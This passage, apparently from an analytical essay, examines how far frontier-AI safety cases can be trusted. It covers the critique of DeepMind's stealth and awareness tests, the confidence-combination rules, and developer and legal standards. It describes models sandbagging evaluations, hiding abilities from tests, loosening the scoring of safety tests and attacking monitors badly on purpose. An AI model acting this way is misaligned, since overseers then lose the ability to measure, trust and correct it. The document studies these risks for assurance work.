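| Eleven awareness tests | Mostly noticing and removing an obstacle to a task | Nine follow the same pattern, so there are about three distinct tests |

In the decision test, models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, which are that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

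Much of the gap comes from testing the model mostly by itself. In a company, the model would work with tools, stored memory and software that breaks a job into steps. An employee might put the relevant facts about the company in the model's instructions, so the model would not have to discover them. Harmless-looking steps might together cause harm without any of them requiring much stealth. For these reasons, the reviewers want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, rather than at least one.

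They also use two accidents to argue against the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases an approved change caused the damage, and nobody had to hide anything for it to happen.

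The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe financial harm, which is $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. DeepMind could still reply that these were accidents, and that a saboteur has to find such an opportunity and get past people who may be looking for sabotage. That is a reasonable defence of the idea that stealth helps, but the premise is that severe harm is impossible without top human-level stealth, and one faulty update is enough to make that doubtful.

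The reviewers judged DeepMind's argument by the standards for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether the company had used it for one or published it as research. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, and considered its gaps typical of the field. Some of their complaints, such as the lack of a formal list of hazards, matter less if the work was exploratory. The doubt about sandbagging matters either way, because it concerns whether the tests measure the abilities at all.

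### Do later models still fail the tests?

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the newer Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, though the report describes five stealth tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level of ability that would cause concern.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro in AI research and misalignment, without giving details, but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify. On Google's own assessment, the argument therefore still held for both models, though outsiders cannot easily tell by how much. Phuong and colleagues called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that the human scores they used as a comparison for stealth came from very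 few people.

Developers are also working to improve some of the abilities that the argument needs models to lack, because an agent is more useful if it understands its surroundings, can plan, and can anticipate what people will think. The reviewers note that Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to cover "immediate successors" for about four months, but did not specify any measurable sign that it no longer applied.

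### A model could underperform on these tests too

A model must recognise a test of situational awareness to fail it on purpose, so it must already have the ability it is hiding. Its failure would look like that of a model without the ability. The doubt about strategic behaviour that Phuong and colleagues wanted to remove therefore also applies to their evidence. They listed sandbagging and evaluation awareness among their defeaters, but the reviewers found that the team had taken no steps to detect either and had not calculated how much the conclusion would change if some of the failures were deliberate.

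Adding another test does not end the regress, because a model that can sandbag convincingly could also hide that ability from a test for sandbagging. Anthropic faced this problem in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which is organised around three claims about its model Claude Opus 4: that it is unreliable on highly complex tasks, is weak at deception on complex tasks, and has no consistent dangerous goals. After each claim, Anthropic considers whether deception could have distorted the evidence. It also warns that it is not highly confident that its sabotage tests drew out the model's full abilities.

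One reply is that if abilities grow gradually, a developer who tests often should see clumsy attempts at sandbagging before any model can hide its abilities well. To sandbag convincingly, a model has to recognise the test, work out which result will look innocent, produce it consistently, and keep the plan out of any reasoning that people read. A weaker model would probably give itself away. Anthropic uses a version of this argument when it cites Claude Opus 4's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation.

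Gemini 3 Pro's scores fit this reply fairly well, since a model determined to hide its situational awareness would have had little reason to solve three of the challenges. But the reply works only if the ability to hide develops late and slowly enough for someone to notice. AISI's results on simulated cyberattacks show that other abilities have grown quickly. The reviewers compare such tests to products with a shelf life, and object that DeepMind gave no reason to believe its tests had not expired.

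The reply also requires the tests themselves to remain trustworthy. The reviewers describe how a misaligned model that helps engineers write software could slightly loosen the scoring in a safety test. A more capable successor might then pass the weakened test months later. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising as developers give models more of this work. A developer who relied on earlier models' failures would therefore need to know that those models had not affected the tests.

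### Evidence that does not need the model's cooperation

Rushby advises responding to a noetic doubt by finding additional evidence or restricting the claim. The additional evidence must not share the flaw in the original evidence. For conventional software, he suggests supplementing tests with static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Static analysis covers every possible execution, but only for limited properties. The nearest equivalents for a frontier model come from interpretability.

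Suppose the model in the table passes ten tests and then the blind audit described earlier, with the same invented error rates. Passing the audit raises confidence that the model is safe from 97.8% to 99.5%, which no number of further tests could do. The new figure is only as reliable as the estimate of how often the auditors miss a hidden objective.

Researchers can also study strategic behaviour with *model organisms*, models they train to have a particular flaw. Anthropic lists such trials among its reasons for thinking that deception did not distort its assessment. If a developer trains twenty models to hide a skill and the standard tests expose nineteen of them, assessors have some basis for estimating P(E | ¬C), the probability that a dangerous model would produce the same clean record. Without such results they are guessing, and applying Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure to a guess gives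 a number that only looks precise. Barrett's team declined to publish numerical weights partly because the probabilities were so subjective. The two members who did the weighing said the exercise helped them examine the evidence, but they did not find its outputs useful.

A developer can instead restrict the claim so that it depends less on what the model chooses to do. If RobotCorp physically limits the force of a robot arm, engineers can test that limit without running the coding agent. If the company denies the agent network access, people can check the network settings. Strategic behaviour does not affect these tests of ordinary equipment, as long as the agent cannot alter the equipment or the settings.

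Safeguards that depend on monitoring are harder to test. Developers can test whether a monitor would catch a scheming model by telling a model to attack it and counting how often the attack succeeds. But a model that wanted the developers to trust the monitor could attack badly on purpose, so they would need further evidence that it had tried its best. Human attackers avoid this problem, though they may be slower than the model or miss an approach it would find. DeepMind's argument has the same weakness, because it assumes that human oversight is effective against AI. The reviewers point out that models can act faster than employees and produce more work than anyone can check, and that the people overseeing them grow tired or come to trust the machine.

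### Is the doubt credible?

A sceptic could say that strategic behaviour is too far-fetched to count as a credible doubt. Assessors do not have to rule out a demon that resets clocks, and perhaps they need not rule out a model with a secret plan. Some evidence supports this view. The Gemini researchers attribute most of the sabotage they saw to role-playing and excessive goal-seeking, neither of which requires a lasting hidden aim. A model that writes in its reasoning that it has noticed a test is concealing little. None of the experiments described above caught a model keeping up a deception across all of its tests and then acting on it in use.

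However, researchers have observed most of the components separately. Models recognise tests, behave differently when they do, and sometimes take harmful actions to achieve a goal. OpenAI's agents also acted stealthily in the Hugging Face incident. This is much better evidence than anyone has for the demon. It makes the doubt credible in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, because a competent assessor has specific reasons to investigate it.

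Google's policy has moved in the same direction. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the ability levels for misalignment were only illustrative, and the company did not tie them to any rule for accepting risk. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, includes a level for stealth and situational awareness that Google formally tracks. Google may still judge the risk from a model that reaches this level acceptable if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the company considers the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

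The second option turns the sceptic's reply into a policy, and it needs its own evidence. A developer usually learns about a model's tendencies by observing its behaviour. That evidence is weakest once the model has reached the tracked level for stealth and awareness, because the model may be able to recognise the tests and hide the tendencies they are meant to detect. The company would then need support from interpretability, model organisms or knowledge of how training produces dangerous tendencies before it could call them "very unlikely".

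Whether a credible doubt is small enough to accept depends on what is at stake. Suppose the 2.2% doubt in the table were correct and a strategically unsafe model would certainly do all the harm it could. If the worst result were $10,000 of wasted work, the expected loss would be about $220, which many companies would accept. If the worst result were $1 billion of damage, the expected loss would be about $22 million. That is too much to accept, so a developer could not rely only on a model's behaviour in tests to establish that it can't cause severe harm, however many tests it had passed.

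## Can the remaining doubt be measured?

The 2.2% in that calculation came from an invented starting estimate. To decide about a real system this way, assessors would need a figure for the doubt left in the whole safety case after they had dealt with every defeater they could find. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, do not expect that figure to be zero, because they accept that even an indefeasible case leaves some uncertainty about the world (how many sensors will fail on a mission) and about the evidence (whether a result is conclusive).

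They also give examples of how both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

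### The risk in the claim and confidence in the argument

RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who has read the safety case might be 95% confident that this claim is true. The 1 in 10,000 describes the agent and its safeguards, while the 95% describes how well the argument supports the claim.

Barrett and colleagues compare the second number to the reliability of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been wrong about sun one time in twenty. The forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past predictions, but frontier developers have no such record of which safety cases turned out to be right, so someone has to estimate the number.

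A developer can often raise confidence by claiming less. For example, it is hard to be confident that a model poses no cyber risk at all, but easier if the claim is that it has at most a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who needs a particular probability to state it in the claim and support it with evidence. They use confidence in the argument mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help.

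### Two rules and the 99.3% result

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby offered two rules for calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in whatever supports it. Let conf(X) be the probability that assessors give to X, and let doubt(X) be 1 − conf(X). For a claim C with a side-claim W and subclaims S₁ to Sₙ, the *product rule* is

conf(C) = conf(W) × conf(S₁) × … × conf(Sₙ)

and the *sum-of-doubts rule* is

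doubt(C) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ).

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on the part of the cyber argument about taking a model offline within seven days. That part has seven components that need a probability. Three are the links between the evidence and the subclaims (on detection, revision and withdrawal), three are the side-claims attached to those links, and the last is the side-claim about delays between the activities. With illustrative values, including 60% for the evidence about detection, the product rule gave 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts rule gave zero, because the doubts added up to more than 100%.

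They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components have the same probability p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum-of-doubts rule requires 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. Under either rule, assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and add that even 95% may not be enough for a high-risk system.

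The seven components are one small part of a safety case. The same arithmetic gives these results for larger arguments:

| Number of components | Overall confidence if each is at 99.3% (product) | Overall confidence if each is at 99.3% (sum of doubts) | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 87% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 70% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 99.95% |

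If a case has fifty components and the whole case is allowed 5% doubt, each component can have only about 0.1%. In the earlier example of a model that might behave strategically, no number of tests could reduce the doubt below 2.2%. A single claim that rested on those tests would use up almost half of the 5%.

### What the rules leave out

The product rule is correct only if the components are independent, and those in the seven-day argument probably are not. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and staff may serve detection, revision and withdrawal. If components tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product. In the extreme case, if seven components at 99.3% all hold or all fail, overall confidence is also 99.3%. The sum-of-doubts rule does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance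 that at least one of several claims is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, however the claims are related.

Both rules also treat the parent claim as true only if every component is true, which is too strict for the seven-day claim. If monitoring takes two days to detect an attack instead of one, but staff revise the safety case in four days instead of five, the developer can still withdraw the model on time. The rules measure confidence that the developer meets every separate limit, which may be lower than confidence that it meets the deadline.

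As a result, adding a claim with any doubt always lowers the total confidence, so a more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed that deleting a whole branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence in its top-level claim. They let assessors correct such results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that this makes the results harder to reproduce.

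The arithmetic changes most when a developer has separate arguments for the same claim. If two arguments are independent, the claim loses its support only when both fail, so assessors can multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. Two independent arguments, each held with 90% confidence, therefore give 99% confidence in the claim.

Suppose the developer found a second line of evidence for each of the three subclaims in the seven-day argument. Assessors would then have to accept ten components: the three subclaims, the four original side-claims, and three new side-claims that each pair of lines is independent. For 95% overall, each component needs about 99.5%. Two independent lines at 93% would be enough for a subclaim, because 0.07 × 0.07 is about 0.005. That makes the target for each line far more realistic than 99.3%. But the seven side-claims have no second line of support, so each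 still needs 99.5%.

### Asking a panel of language models

All these calculations need starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain some with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead of people, and divided 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst, among them. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers stayed consistent between rounds.

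To check the method, they gave the panel 100 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after December 1, 2023. The model's knowledge ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Barrett and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to the panel because the human forecasters could use more recent news. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

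Good calibration is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated.

The team then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel's estimates ranged from 62% to 73% for seven of them, but it gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and evade fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

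This consistency makes the method reproducible, as Barrett and colleagues intended, but it does not make the estimates accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The model's knowledge cutoff also predates most of the research on strategic behaviour, so its 19% estimate for scheming could not reflect that research. Metaculus forecasts can eventually be checked against an outcome, but no scheduled announcement will settle whether combined test scores hid a model's real capabilities.

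Even if we accept the estimates, they leave far less confidence than the rules require. The least likely defeater leaves 81% confidence in whatever it challenges, compared with the 99.3% needed for a very small argument. Barrett and colleagues reply that developers should be able to mitigate most of the eight defeaters before they finish a safety case. Estimates made after that work would be more relevant, but someone would still have to show that they were right.

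Safety practitioners share these reservations. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce complicated evidence to a single number. Diemert and colleagues also describe a simpler measure, the number of known defeaters a team has resolved. RobotCorp would score 1 out of 18. The count is easy to check, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one and leaves out doubts nobody has thought of.

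Another option is to record ignorance separately. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes using Subjective Logic, which divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An assessor with no evidence and one with strong evidence on both sides might each say "50%", but this notation would distinguish them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because they want assessors to settle whether an argument is sound before asking how strong it is.

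### The rules that replaced them

In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their recommendation of both rules for general use, in a note added to their paper on confidence. Their replacement, published that December, starts from the reason an argument has several subclaims. Assessors imagine all the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false and ask which ones each subclaim eliminates. The right calculation depends on how the sets of scenarios eliminated by each subclaim are related.

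Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the choices with three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent lines of support | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each covers different circumstances | Average them, weighted by share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
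| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply the confidences, each assuming that the earlier subclaims hold (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| Old product rule | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Old sum-of-doubts rule | Add the doubts | 55% |

Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim, which can undo much of the gain. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. But if assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the methods are independent and sufficiently different, the total falls to just under 90%, less than testing gave alone.

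For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which others. They use one to study software tests whose results engineers may misjudge. In their example, which uses invented figures, faulty software has a 33% chance of passing. If engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test against, they can judge results more reliably, and the chance falls to 13%. The figures themselves mean little, but the exercise helps engineers notice a part of the argument they had assumed was correct.

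Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day argument to see whether the new rules make Barrett and colleagues' result less discouraging. With the side-claims about evidence included, confidence was 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for withdrawal. Because each activity depends on the one before, the new method multiplies these figures, as the old product rule did, and gives the same 22%. The last side-claim, about delays, reduces this to the 20% that Barrett and colleagues found. Bloomfield and Rushby call the product exact in this case, but it is exact only for the chance that the developer meets all three limits.

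A second source of evidence would help a little. The 48% for detection comes from 60% for the evidence and 80% for its side-claim. If the developer added an independent source that was also worth 60%, the combined evidence would be worth 84%, and the overall 22% would become 30%. Perfect evidence about detection would raise the 22% only to 36%, because the side-claim and the other two subclaims would be as doubtful as before.

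The new rules therefore help most when a developer has several independent lines of evidence for the doubtful parts of a case. Developers of frontier AI often lack such independent evidence, because a model that behaves strategically could defeat all of their behavioural tests at once.

The averaging rule gives a higher figure, which can be misleading. Suppose a developer has 95% confidence that its safeguards can handle each of twenty equally likely hazards. The average is 95%, a reasonable estimate of the chance that the safeguards will handle whichever hazard arises. If the hazards are independent, the chance that the safeguards can handle all twenty is only 36%. The claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" is closer to a claim about all the hazards, since many of them will arise once a model is public.

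### Twelve methods and their implausible results

Bloomfield and Rushby designed their method partly in response to Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who examined 12 earlier proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway changed some details in the examples that the methods' inventors had published. Bloomfield and Rushby report that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

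One of the examples concerns the claim that a list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence in that claim, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. An assessor could be almost certain that hazards were missing and still get a high confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method multiplies by the confidence in this side-claim, so it gives 76.5% in the first case and 0.009% in the second.

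Another example shows how much average confidence can depend on how a developer divides an argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this example contrived. They answer that arguments usually divide in a natural way, and that each smaller subclaim would have less evidence behind it and deserve less confidence.

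That answer works better for the parts of an aircraft than for misuse of a language model. A developer could easily list ten kinds of familiar cyberattack and put every unfamiliar kind under one heading. Weighting each subclaim by its share of the risk would correct the distortion, but it would require estimating how much of the risk comes from attacks nobody has seen.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main defence is that they calculate confidence only after assessors have judged the argument sound. Assessors would reject a subclaim with 50% confidence before it entered an average. This deals with the most absurd results, but a subclaim with 85% confidence might well pass the first check and then barely lower the average of nineteen stronger ones. Graydon and Holloway also complained that inventors of these methods illustrate them with examples and rarely test them in experiments or against historical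 cases. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the published counterexamples, but they too rely on examples.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Confidence in an argument affects the risk that a decision-maker should expect. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about estimates of very unlikely disasters. An estimate of one in a million is conditional on the reasoning behind it, and people make mistakes in their theories, models and calculations more often than once in a million times. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula of the same kind, based on guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

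R = Pok × Rok + (1 − Pok) × R¬ok

- R is the overall risk.
- Pok is the probability that the argument is correct.
- Rok is the risk if the argument is correct.
- R¬ok is the risk if it is not.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million if the safety argument is sound and one in a hundred if it is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is 1%. Then

R = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

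or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the risk that the argument itself gives, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If engineers improved the system until the sound argument gave a risk of one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
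| 0.1% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 500,000 |

On these assumptions, a developer would need more than 99.99% confidence in the whole argument to bring the overall risk to one in a million, even if the risk were zero when the argument is sound. For an argument with fifty components that must all hold, the old rules would require about 99.9998% confidence in each. No method described here can justify a figure like that for a frontier model, so a developer's claim of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe rests mostly on its own assumptions.

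A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, just as it really was two o'clock even though Alice's clock had stopped. R¬ok, the risk if the argument is flawed, could therefore be very low, which would make the formula's result more reassuring. Engineers can estimate R¬ok for a new airliner from the record of similar aircraft. For a model with new capabilities, the developer has to estimate how dangerous the model would be if the main explanation of its safety were mistaken, and past models may be a poor guide.

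Reducing R¬ok, the risk if the safety case is flawed, may be easier than perfecting the case. With 95% confidence in its safety case, RobotCorp could meet its target of 1 in 10,000 only if R¬ok were below 1 in 500. Physical limits on the robots could make that believable, as long as the argument for those limits did not share the flaw. A developer that releases a model to the public has fewer ways to limit the damage.

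In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors record the possibility of an unidentified flaw as a residual doubt, even though they cannot trace it to any particular part of the argument. But even a 1% chance of such a flaw would be very hard to accept as residual for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

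## What level of justification do developers and laws ask for now?

In safety policies published in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ask that protections be "sufficient", an argument be "strong" or a danger be "very unlikely". They do not claim to have removed every credible doubt. A developer can honestly meet any of these standards while knowing of a doubt that would change its decision if it proved true.

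### OpenAI's north star

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI writes that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

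OpenAI's reason is a good one. An aircraft maker can rely on experience with similar aircraft, whereas evidence about one model may not carry over to a more capable one. But the concession means that a team could supply the required documentation, fall short of the safety case OpenAI hopes for, and continue the run.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the headings of the guidelines, several of which resemble parts of Assurance 2.0. OpenAI wants teams to hold pre-mortems, record dissents, and check that their account of residual risk is complete. Mowshowitz thinks that following the whole list would leave developers "miles ahead" of where they are. He doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on enumeration, which raises the old problem of knowing whether a list of hazards is complete.

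The guidelines also cover only part of a model's life. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment, either inside the company or to the public.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. At each stage, the combined protections must be "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during research it depends heavily on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and other security measures.

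RobotCorp did the same when it stopped relying on what its coding agent was unable to do. OpenAI leaves the doubt about the model's aims unresolved and tries to make it matter less. This becomes harder later because a model that is useful to the public needs access to the outside world. OpenAI accepts that alignment and system-level controls become more important as access grows. The company therefore relies most on alignment when a mistake would affect the most people.

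OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses similar wording. Before releasing a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability, the company must have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite these rules.

On November 30, OpenAI went further and proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer might choose that threshold because the reasoning of a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

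### Anthropic's strong argument

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 lists dangerous capabilities and the case a developer should make once its models reach each one. If models could undermine the company that built them, the developer "should make a strong argument" that the models will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic does not give a probability for "strong", and it admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

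These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It expects to meet the one on sabotage, but "cannot make guarantees" about a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It promises more only in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay its work to get that argument for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

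Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since a careful developer that stops may leave frontier development to careless ones. It had also found the evidence hard to assess. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

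Anthropic does promise unconditionally to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether and why the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. A developer could in principle justify this kind of decision indefeasibly, because indefeasibility concerns doubts that would change the decision, and a large benefit can outweigh many small doubts. But the developer would then have to address credible doubts about the benefits as well as the risks.

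The policy also lets Anthropic argue partly from *marginal* risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If it does, it must say so and describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. An unresolved doubt serious enough to stop a release one year might then not stop it the next, because a rival had since released something equally dangerous.

Once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful analysis of whether the systems have manipulated the key evidence. This recommendation is close to Rushby's idea of noetic defeat.

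### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks the case against dangerous misalignment into numbered claims, most of which express a degree of likelihood. One is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that nobody has discovered is "very unlikely". Four lines of support lie beneath it:

| Line of support | How unlikely it makes undiscovered misalignment |
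|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence justifies "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. As an invented example, "unlikely" could mean a 10% chance and "somewhat unlikely" a 30% chance. If the four lines were independent, assessors could multiply the chances to get 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0009, just under one in a thousand. If the same flaw affected all four, the chance could still be 10%. A strategic model could distort both the alignment assessment and experience with earlier models, because both rely on how models behave while people are studying them.

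Another claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is the side-claim that the hazard list is complete. Anthropic deserves credit for stating it openly and arguing for it. The company also acknowledges that its assessment might be wrong. For example, models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, relevant tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears. Assurance 2.0 would treat each of these as an open doubt, but Anthropic lists them as limitations of a report whose conclusions it has already drawn.

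On October 20, the non-profit evaluator METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. Bloomfield and Rushby would not accept that combination as a pass, because a conclusion can be true without being justified.

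The wording of Google's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's. Its test can be whether a model is "very unlikely" to have dangerous tendencies.

### What the law adds

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several laws, including California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), so it shows how one developer understands its legal duties. It is also the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

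The document covers severe harms, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI will deploy a model only if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

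That last requirement is stricter than some published practice. Reviewers found that Google DeepMind's scheming argument lacked a sign of when it would expire, and a written list of such conditions would supply one. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. In such cases doubt counts against the developer, as Bloomfield and Rushby would want.

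This standard is still much weaker than indefeasible justification. OpenAI bases its conclusion about thresholds on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and that wording does not commit it to answering every credible doubt. If OpenAI has understood its duties correctly, a developer can comply with both regimes while such doubts remain, as long as it judges the risk acceptable and records its reasons.

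GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which helps explain why legal and company language are similar. Lawmakers who build on these frameworks can make the developers' promises public and easier to enforce, but they are unlikely to get a stricter standard of proof than the developers already chose. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI has since asked Congress for a federal law similar to Illinois' SB 315 that would also override state laws on the same risks.

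### Who decides what is sufficient?

Words like "sufficient" and "acceptable" mean whatever the people applying them take them to mean, so it matters who those people are:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines: approving a frontier run | Research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist | Staff who record dissents |
| OpenAI's staged reviews: moving a model to its next stage | OpenAI | An internal advisory group may review the decision; a board committee oversees it |
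| OpenAI's 2025 framework: safeguards for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI's leadership | The advisory group recommends; the board committee oversees |
| Anthropic's policy: adequacy of a risk assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |

In every row the developer makes the decision. If a safety case is like a trial, the defence here also supplies the judge.

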